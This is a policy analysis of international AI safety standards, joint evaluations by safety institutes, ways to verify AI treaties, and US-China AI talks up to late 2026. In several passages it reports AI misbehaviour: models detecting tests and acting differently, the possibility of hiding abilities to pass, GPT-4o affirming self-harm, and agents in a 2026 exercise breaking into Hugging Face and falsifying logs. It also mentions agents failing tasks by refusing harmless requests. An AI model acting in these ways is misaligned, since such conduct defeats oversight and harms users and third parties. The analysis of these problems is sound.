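Standards bodies produce several kinds of standard, and only some contain a pass mark. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) distinguishes standards for terminology, management processes, measurement, the testing and performance of products, and making systems work together. The main international forum is a joint AI committee of two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By August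 2024, the committee had published 31 AI standards and was developing 35 more. Until then, standards bodies had worked mostly on shared vocabulary and general AI, and had done little work specific to frontier models.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard. An organisation that wants a certificate must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. The auditor checks how the organisation makes decisions, without testing whether its model can, for example, break into a power station's computer systems. The organisation also decides for itself which risks to accept, so a developer could follow its own procedure for cyber risk and still release a model that another certified developer would have held back.

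A performance standard prescribes the result. In the cyber example, a company could not sell a model above the threshold until the model's safeguards had withstood a specified attack, however good the company's paperwork was.

Management standards are still useful. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and a company with sound procedures is more likely to use them. But such standards let the company choose its release date and give rivals little evidence of how much care the company took, so they could make a race somewhat safer without slowing it.

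A performance standard could slow a race because it can stop a release. It also gives companies a reason to compete on safeguards, since whoever passes first can sell first. But the leader usually reaches the threshold first, so rivals can close the gap while it waits. A rule about release also leaves the developer free to use the model internally, including to build the next one. Bengio and colleagues want outside authorities to know when models in internal use cross regulatory thresholds. To restrain the race itself, a standard would have to go further and set conditions on internal use or training.

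### Where the existing instruments stand

Governments came closest to a common performance standard at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Twenty-seven of them and the EU promised to agree on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Their examples were models that could evade human oversight or help non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. The signatories included the United States but not China.

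The Seoul governments' promise has produced no common thresholds. The declaration from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, set none. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed agreed thresholds among research priorities, and the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' Call two months later set none either. The Seoul governments had attached no test or penalty to their promise, so it could lapse without anyone breaking a rule.

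Sixteen companies made a parallel promise at Seoul. Each would set its own thresholds for unacceptable risk and would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not sufficiently reduce. Companies publish these policies as frontier safety frameworks, which contain real performance rules but can be rewritten by the company that wrote them. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies recently revised their frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds or new regulations took effect. A company may have a good reason to move a limit, such as learning that a test was misleading, but a rival cannot easily tell whether that was the reason or the limit had become inconvenient.

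The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, falls between a management and a performance standard. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires developers to always examine four risks, including cyberattacks. Developers define measurable levels of risk, test against them, usually bring in independent evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. They must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria. The AI Office can question those criteria, and the Act gives the EU enforcement powers, but two signatories may still set different limits on acceptable risk.

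| Instrument | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | The organisation; an auditor checks its procedures | Correction, or loss of the certificate |
| Company frameworks | The company | The company, sometimes with outsiders | The company decides |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, which reports to the AI Office | The company and usually independent evaluators | No release until the risk is acceptable |
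| Seoul pledge by governments | Governments jointly | Never settled | Never settled |

The race models assume a common safety level, but none of these instruments yet holds every frontier developer to one. They mostly require each company to choose its own level and explain the choice.

### Whether different examiners get the same result

The institutes' network has published three joint exercises that bear on how far examiners in different countries agree.

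In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams then shared their code and records, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. With these differences corrected, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

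The scores also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer, but here nobody had made a mistake. Britain's score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the United States' 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining its instructions. For a test of dangerous abilities, the highest score is probably the most relevant, because a determined attacker would also refine the instructions. A standard would therefore have to specify how much effort testers must put into getting the model's best performance.

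The second exercise compared safeguards across ten languages, from English and French to Kiswahili and Telugu. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly somewhat worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points.

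Singapore ran the main tests this time, so the exercise shows less about whether institutes agree with each other than about whether people agree with an AI judge. A third AI model judged every answer, and speakers of each language then checked its verdicts. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. They disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, which the AI judge had accepted because of the warning.

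Differences in local law also caused problems. Canada's team, which assessed the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a valid test under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Because laws differ, examiners who agree on what a model did can still disagree on whether it did anything wrong.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Besides the hacking tasks, Seah and colleagues describe tests of fraud and of leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with one large closed model and one smaller open-weight model as agents. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The failure rates overstate the danger, because examiners also failed agents for refusing harmless requests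 and, in some tasks, for technical incompetence. One AI judge disagreed with human assessors in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Human assessors also disagreed, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The results came from a single run of each model in each language, and a gap of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. The exercises are therefore poor evidence of how safe any model is, but better evidence that governments can find out why their results differ if they share their code and records with each other. Friendly institutes did this with a model that anyone could download, which is much easier than resolving a dispute between rivals over an unreleased system.

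### Why measurement is the weak point

The SQuAD2.0 scores were more than nine points apart even though all three institutes worked in good faith. In the race models, a state can gain by falling slightly short of a standard. Test scores and safety levels are measured on different scales, but honest variation of this size would make a small, deliberate shortfall very hard to prove.

As models improve, a test can stop distinguishing between them. When the institutes chose GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 for their first exercise, they acknowledged that models were probably already close to the maximum score. That did not matter in a trial of methods, but a safety standard built on such a test could not separate a moderately capable model from an extremely capable one. Thresholds based on human experts will also need replacing. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which frontier models surpassed PhD-level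 experts at helping to develop laboratory protocols in virology. Once most new models exceed expert level, someone has to choose a new threshold, and by then companies will know which of their products it would stop.

A more serious problem is that some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 frequently showed awareness of being tested. It concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Some agents in the joint exercise also noticed that they were in a simulation. One agent, asked to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, complied and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly. The examiners therefore saw a failure that might not have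 occurred in real life. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a model that hides an ability during a test can wrongly pass.

Even a well-designed test shows only the worst behaviour that the examiners found. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations missed that GPT-4o was too inclined to agree with users, which led it to affirm unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Test results can therefore justify stopping a release, but cannot by themselves show that a model is safe.

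Examiners can test a version of the model without its trained refusals, which shows more of what it can do. They can also make tests look more like ordinary use, and register their methods in advance so that nobody chooses the scoring after seeing the results. A standard could require a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer states its assumptions and explains why the whole system is safe enough. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, although an examiner would still have to judge the argument.

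The institutes have moved in this direction. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents as a renewed focus on how to test AI. In July 2026 the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced the network's guidance on tests that score answers without direct human judgement, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. Such guidance can bring scores closer together, but it does not determine which score should stop a release.

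### Writing standards fast enough

A new ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and committees typically revise standards every five years. On a five-year cycle, the first routine revision of ISO/IEC 42001 would come at the end of 2028.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones. Suppose an ISO committee starts drafting a limit when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability. By the time the committee publishes the limit, an open-weight model with the same ability may have been available to download for two years or more.

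ISO committees could move faster, since they may start a revision at any time. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that a small group of institutes write a standard first and submit it to ISO later.

Standard-writers could also separate the lasting requirements from those that date quickly. The main document would change slowly and contain the duty to test for cyber risk, the right of outside examiners to have access, and the rule that failing a test stops release. A technical body would update the tasks and pass marks every few months. The EU did something similar with the AI Act. Experts drafted the Code of Practice in less than a year, well before formal European standards could be ready. The drawback is that whoever updates the pass mark can decide which companies may sell their products, so a government that accepted the main document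 would still want a say in the updates.

### Which countries could agree on what

The same 2024 paper compares how quickly three possible groups of standard-writers could respond, how legitimate others would find them and how much expertise they would have.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and testing |
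| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management processes, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Terminology and compatibility between systems |

These ratings are judgements, and the paper gives no measurements to support them. Its first group was supposed to be like-minded, yet the United States did not take part in the second and third joint exercises. The pattern still counts against the hope that standards will prevent an arms race, because the paper places safety thresholds, the standards most able to slow a race, in the group that leaves out China. It predicts that a group including China would agree mainly on processes, which restrain a race much less.

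That may be too pessimistic. The paper itself mentions a Chinese draft standard with specific tests that a generative AI model must pass before registration, so Chinese regulators are familiar with the idea of a pass mark. But their early standards dealt largely with content, deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, and testing its own companies' products does not commit a government to a limit that foreigners helped to set.

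The *Singapore Consensus* gives firmer grounds for thinking rivals could discuss thresholds. Its more than 100 contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They look for "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing what they know, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Their first example is carefully defined risk thresholds, followed by risk-management standards, evaluations and some verification methods. A company can state how much help with cyberattacks it considers unacceptable without revealing anything about how to build a better model. But the *Consensus* deals with research priorities and binds no company or government, and its contributors left the thresholds themselves for later work.

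Rivals would find it harder to share the tests. If developers see the tasks in advance, they can train a model to do well on them, or to do badly on purpose. A demanding set of hacking tasks can also help someone train a model to hack better. Bengio and colleagues propose secure facilities in which examiners cannot copy the model and developers cannot see exactly which tests the examiners run. They consider such facilities technically possible, but say that developers' current practice falls short of what could be built.

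## How rivals could check each other's compliance

Exact tests and pass marks do little to reassure a rival that cannot tell whether anyone ran the tests. To rely on a standard, each side would have to find out whether the other has a large training run under way, what it is training, whether it has undeclared computing power, and whether the model people now use is the one examiners tested.

A state that wanted to cheat would choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of spotting a faked test result but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A state that built the data centre would face a 20% risk of discovery, however good the other checks were. The paper, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, covers only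 activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Smaller activities would need more precise and more intrusive checks.

### A treaty with numbers in it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt the development of superintelligence, so their draft is much stricter than a standard that lets development continue. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Most of the draft's obligations include a number, so readers can see what inspectors would have to do.

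The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²², anyone may train freely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover training at a scale developers had already reached by 2025.

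Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses a compute limit as a proxy. Ideally, a developer would need international approval of its safety case, but the science is too undeveloped for that. An inspector could therefore confirm that a country had kept to the limit without learning whether its models were safe.

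Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a high-end Nvidia chip) must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters get there much sooner, but they are also easier to find. Scher and colleagues rate how much each method would help one country check another:

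| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Satellites | Power monitoring | Inspections | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | No use | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | No use | No use | Very useful | Very useful |
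| 16 | 2 years | No use | No use | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The times matter as much as the ratings, because a data centre with 10,000 chips, which satellites can easily find, could break the limit in little more than a day. One with 100,000 chips could do so in about three hours. Inspectors would therefore have to know about the data centre and have monitoring in place before the run began.

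### Finding the chips

Governments can trace advanced chips because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines this requires. Sales records show who bought chips and how many, without revealing much to a rival about anyone's models. Sellers already keep these records, so this method is fairly ready to use.

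Its weak point is the chips that are already unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which also has a growing chip industry. Even 100,000 H100s, gathered in one place, could break the 10²⁴ limit in three hours.

States can already use satellite images and power data to find large data centres without the other country's help. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. The heavy transmission lines and waste heat are visible from above. The country under observation reveals little beyond the location and size of its data centres. But aluminium smelters and desalination plants need similar power lines, so inspectors may have to visit a suspicious site. The images also cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or running existing ones for customers.

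Large sites may also become less important. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes worst-case assumptions, including that developers will be able to train one model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a full list of the largest sites would be much weaker evidence of compliance than it is today.

Inspectors can determine whether a building contains AI chips. The draft gives a country 24 hours to admit them after a formal challenge. It allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country and lets the inspected country help choose the team. However, an Executive Council must first approve each challenge by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate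 as a sign of a violation, but under the draft the council must also agree on any formal finding.

Inspectors visiting a site can see that chips are present and running, but not what they are computing. They can also verify that chips are switched off, and the draft requires this wherever better checks are lacking. This check would be reliable at known sites, but it would mean losing everything useful the chips could do.

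### Finding out what the chips do

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check how chips are used. One uses security features, known as confidential computing, that some leading chips already have. These features let a chip process data that its operator cannot read, and they provide evidence of which code the chip ran. They could give the most complete picture of a chip's work. But current chips would probably not withstand tampering by a determined state that possesses them, and any newly designed feature would take years to spread through the world's stock of chips.

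Devices outside the chip would be easier to add to existing data centres. A network tap records the data that chips exchange, so inspectors can compare it with what the operator declared. Unless the analysis is confidential, the rival could learn almost everything about the model. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and deploy outside devices after as little as several months of focused work, though they see many open questions about the cost and difficulty of using them at scale. Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the analysis of their data among unsolved research problems.

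The third approach compares the computing a site has done with the work its operator declares. Sensors estimate the total from power use and other physical signs, and inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work on machines they trust. If the declared work is genuine and adds up to the total, no capacity is left for a secret run. The sensors reveal little, but repeating the work involves the developer's code and data. An imprecise estimate could also hide a secret run. If it were off by 5%, a site with 100,000 H100s might have the equivalent of 5,000 unaccounted for, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in under two and a half days.

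Baker and colleagues concluded in mid-2025 that states could probably evade all the technical methods for checking compliance until researchers made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues were more hopeful, expecting that a few years of intense work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. Both groups thought this progress would require serious investment, so they disagreed less about what worked in 2025 than about how hard the remaining problems were.

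### Evaluators, informants and researchers

People can notice things that sensors can't detect, such as whether a company postponed a release after a bad result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies. These evaluators could check that staff ran the agreed tests on the right model and did not ignore the results. Companies could admit them without waiting for new hardware.

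Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that such evaluators solve the problem inside the laboratory but not between strategic rivals. An evaluator whom Washington trusts gives Beijing little assurance about an American company. Beijing would get more assurance from an evaluator it trusts, but that evaluator would also learn things the company wants to hide from China. The draft treaty would still place both American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations. Harack and colleagues say that schemes relying on people are quick to set up, but too insecure and unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

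Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use. The draft bans retaliation, voids any confidentiality contract that would stop a person reporting a violation, and offers informants and their families asylum. A narrow report to inspectors need not reveal much beyond the violation. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues rate these programmes very useful for clusters of every size. That seems too generous for a cluster of 16 chips, which fits in two servers that very few people need to know about. A lack of reports is also weaker evidence of compliance in a country where people are afraid to speak, so a state with a free press may be easier to check than one without.

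Checks on people would become more important as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall to 1/27 of its original level in three years, and a capability that once took 16 unmonitored chips two years to reach would take them 27 days.

The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, as well as training itself. To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that tracking them is conceivable, but attendance at the top AI conferences is about 70,000. A small group working on a new idea with ordinary computers would be very hard to find,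 and these checks would intrude on the lives of people who had done nothing wrong.

### Proof without exposure

A check thorough enough to build trust can also reveal the secrets a state most wants to protect. An inspector who reads training code to confirm it is permitted can remember how it works, and anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that a method that is reasonable for traffic data may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. A leading country has the most to lose from a leak, so it might reject an inspection that its rival would need before agreeing to limits.

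Harack and colleagues propose a way to let machines see the secrets while people see only the verdict:

1. While a data centre works, trusted hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the exact data, code and model parameters without revealing them.
2. The state later sends the real material, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together.
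3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the string, so the state cannot substitute a safer model.
4. They run the other side's tests, whose contents also stay secret.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

If the hardware also produces a cryptographic commitment to the model in use, the same method can show that examiners tested that model and not another. The cryptography is mature, but the scheme as a whole is not. Each side must trust the hardware that produces the strings, and nobody can check the complete structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The United States would have to trust chips from Huawei, and China would have to trust chips from Nvidia. Outside devices are easier to trust because engineers can build them with older manufacturing methods that both sides could supervise.

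The neutral data centre would hold both countries' most valuable secrets in one place, which makes it an obvious target for theft. Harack and colleagues say a realistic plan for securing it still has to be developed. Each country would also have to believe that its rival's secret tests did only what the rival claimed. The researchers suggest testing the tests themselves, which might make deception harder but could never rule it out.

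States could also protect their secrets by agreeing to limit inspections. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, and lets them rely more on automated checks and less on physical access at military and intelligence sites. Scher and colleagues concede that other members may find this unfair. It also weakens human inspection where a rival has most reason to fear a secret project. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can see the chips without seeing the equipment. They also recommend allowing a delay between an activity and its inspection.

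Some monitoring devices would also give their controllers power over others. The draft allows for chips that the Executive Council can switch off remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such controls. But Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that engineers could build tools that make AI governance credible without making states or companies expose their secrets. Those tools would need trials against skilled attackers before a government should rely on them for its security.

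### What a small state would have to accept

A country without large data centres would still have many obligations under the draft. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building count as a covered cluster, so a single university could bring its government under the inspection rules. The government would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. It would need approval to move AI chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. It would also need an agency to stay in contact with AI researchers and punish forbidden work. A country with few chips would face fewer inspections than one with many, but would need much the same laws and officials.

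A smaller member country would have far less say than the two leading powers. The Executive Council sets policy, can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body, and can amend the treaty without other members' consent. Other members may recommend amendments, send a representative to the division that classifies research, and attend a review conference every three years. A Kenyan laboratory that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² operations would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work. In return, the country could keep using AI chips, and its requests to buy more would be approved by default. It would pay nothing towards the regular budget, which the council members fund.

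A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its covered chips. Members could impose sanctions on a country outside the treaty, or as a last resort use military force, to stop it developing superintelligence.

### Checks in place of trust

Wagman, who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the first workable pact should not depend on Washington and Beijing trusting each other. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in chip use or AI systems doing much more of the research that improves AI. If these signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, both would slow or pause specified work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that cheating must be detectable and have consequences serious enough to make complying the better choice.

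The loss needed to deter a state from cheating depends on how likely its rival is to detect the cheating. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if its rival catches it, and that the chance of getting caught is p. The state can expect to lose by cheating if pL is greater than (1 − p)G. If the chance of detection is 50%, the loss only has to exceed the gain, but if it is 10%, the loss has to be more than nine times the gain.

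Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak detection, but only if someone can impose them on the United States or China. Under the draft, either country could block a council decision against itself, leaving its rival to act alone. The rival could impose sanctions or resume racing, but racing would do little to punish a cheat that is already far ahead. That makes early detection more important. Outsiders may notice one of Wagman's warning signs, a large increase in chips, but they would need access to a company to check another, how much research its AI systems do.

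In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) think the whole project is unrealistic. Nuclear weapons need scarce or bulky materials that inspectors can look for, whereas the cost of training advanced AI is changing rapidly. Monitoring would probably require deep access to models, datasets and private code, which competing states are very unlikely to grant. They add that countries cheat when their security or prosperity is at risk.

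Their point about access is strong against any rule that depends on a model's contents or behaviour, but weaker against rules on large data centres, which rivals can partly check from outside. The later schemes for confidential checks respond directly to this point but are so far untested. The fact that countries cheat is a reason to reject promises nobody can verify, but it does not show that every check would fail. Nuclear inspectors work with countries that have reasons to cheat, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the inspectors' methods one by one for use in AI.

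### Which rules rivals could check

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they introduced them that day, but could after five years of serious effort. For detailed rules on AI weapons, they expected verification to improve only from very limited to limited. Combined with the other evidence on each method, this suggests the following picture:

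| Rule | Can rivals check it with existing methods? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declare very large data centres | Mostly | Shows where chips are, not what they do |
| Switch off known data centres | Yes, with inspectors present | Hidden sites, and the loss of useful computing |
| Run agreed tests on open-weight models | Yes, since anyone can run them | Examiners may disagree about methods |
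| Follow a safety management process | Only in part | Documents may not match practice |
| Pass agreed tests before releasing a closed model | Not reliably | Proving which model is in use without exposing it |
| Stay below a training limit while chips keep running | Not reliably | Monitoring devices need more development |
| Stop certain kinds of research | Only weakly | Small groups need little equipment |
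| Limit how AI weapons behave | Hardly at all | Military secrecy and mobile devices |

The rules that could slow a race without shutting down data centres are mostly in the second half of the table. Negotiators could still start with declarations of large data centres and protection for whistleblowers, then add training limits once the devices have survived serious attempts to break them. Arms control has proceeded this way before, when the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions because other countries had difficulty detecting them.

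## Whether the United States and China would accept common standards

Even a verifiable rule is of little use if rivals refuse to sign it. By late November 2026, the United States and China had accepted no common limit on what their developers may build or release, but they had agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. American officials also spoke of an understanding on military AI and of future joint guardrails.

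China has been more willing than the United States to sign general statements on AI. In February 2025 it signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* at the Paris summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the American refusal is good evidence that Washington disliked international declarations on AI. China's signature is much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a limit, because the statement required nothing of Chinese developers that an examiner could test.

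By May 2026, the US and Chinese governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to build rules around American practices and values and "roll those out to the world". Such a standard might be good, but China would have no part in writing it.

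### Incidents, a proposal and an accord

Events that summer gave the US-Chinese talks a more specific subject. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, described the case in a report on the talks. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

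Until then, people who warned about such behaviour had relied mostly on laboratory tests and predictions. These agents had entered outsiders' systems, including a foreign government's, and officials could now ask what would have happened if the health portal had been Chinese. The incidents gave advocates of restraint recent examples, which the Finnish and Norwegian leaders cited in their Call. They did not start the US-Chinese talks, which were already under way in May, or persuade President Trump to support regulation.

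On 12 September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted the evaluators first, then coordination between companies on the pace of development, then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment and agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, while Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

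The firm commitments covered only the evaluators, who need not delay a company. Coordinating the pace of development is much harder, because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law unless a government approves it, and a pact between American companies would leave out Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The White House took up the least demanding part of this agenda. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce it. The accord shows that the administration will back safety procedures if companies consent to them, but it gives Beijing very little, because it contains no American government promises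 to China and no commitment by the companies to limit how fast they develop AI.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

In September 2026, US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to the news service of China's state broadcaster (央视新闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

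Trump then played down the subject. On 24 September, the day of his White House summit with Xi Jinping, he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards that day to keep AI under human control, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that the governments were discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public.

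On 25 September, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would also call the technology "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred term. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, soon wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States had also asked the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to govern AI.

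Bessent sounded more ambitious on 10 November. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

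Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders as taking opposite approaches, and Trump did declare in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But he also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that they would set up "some joint guardrails,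 the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content or timing.

Most of these statements are consistent if Trump objects to rules made by international bodies but is open to a deal between two leaders. His 24 September remark does not fit that explanation, so he may have changed his mind. Either way, a policy that changed this much in two months could change back. Xi's position has been steadier but vaguer. "Human control" could mean anything from an off switch to a ban on certain kinds of training, and he has not publicly specified a test for it.

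The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither the meeting nor its outcome has been confirmed. Officials were preparing it through the trade talks, which gives the dialogue a regular channel but also means that disputes over tariffs and chips could disrupt it. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

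### How an incident channel would work

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. Its purpose is to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Experts who spoke to VOA described several of its likely parts, and a full sequence would run roughly like this:

1. A developer discovers that one of its AI systems has done something serious without authorisation, such as breaking into a foreign network.
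2. The developer reports this to its own government.
3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on.
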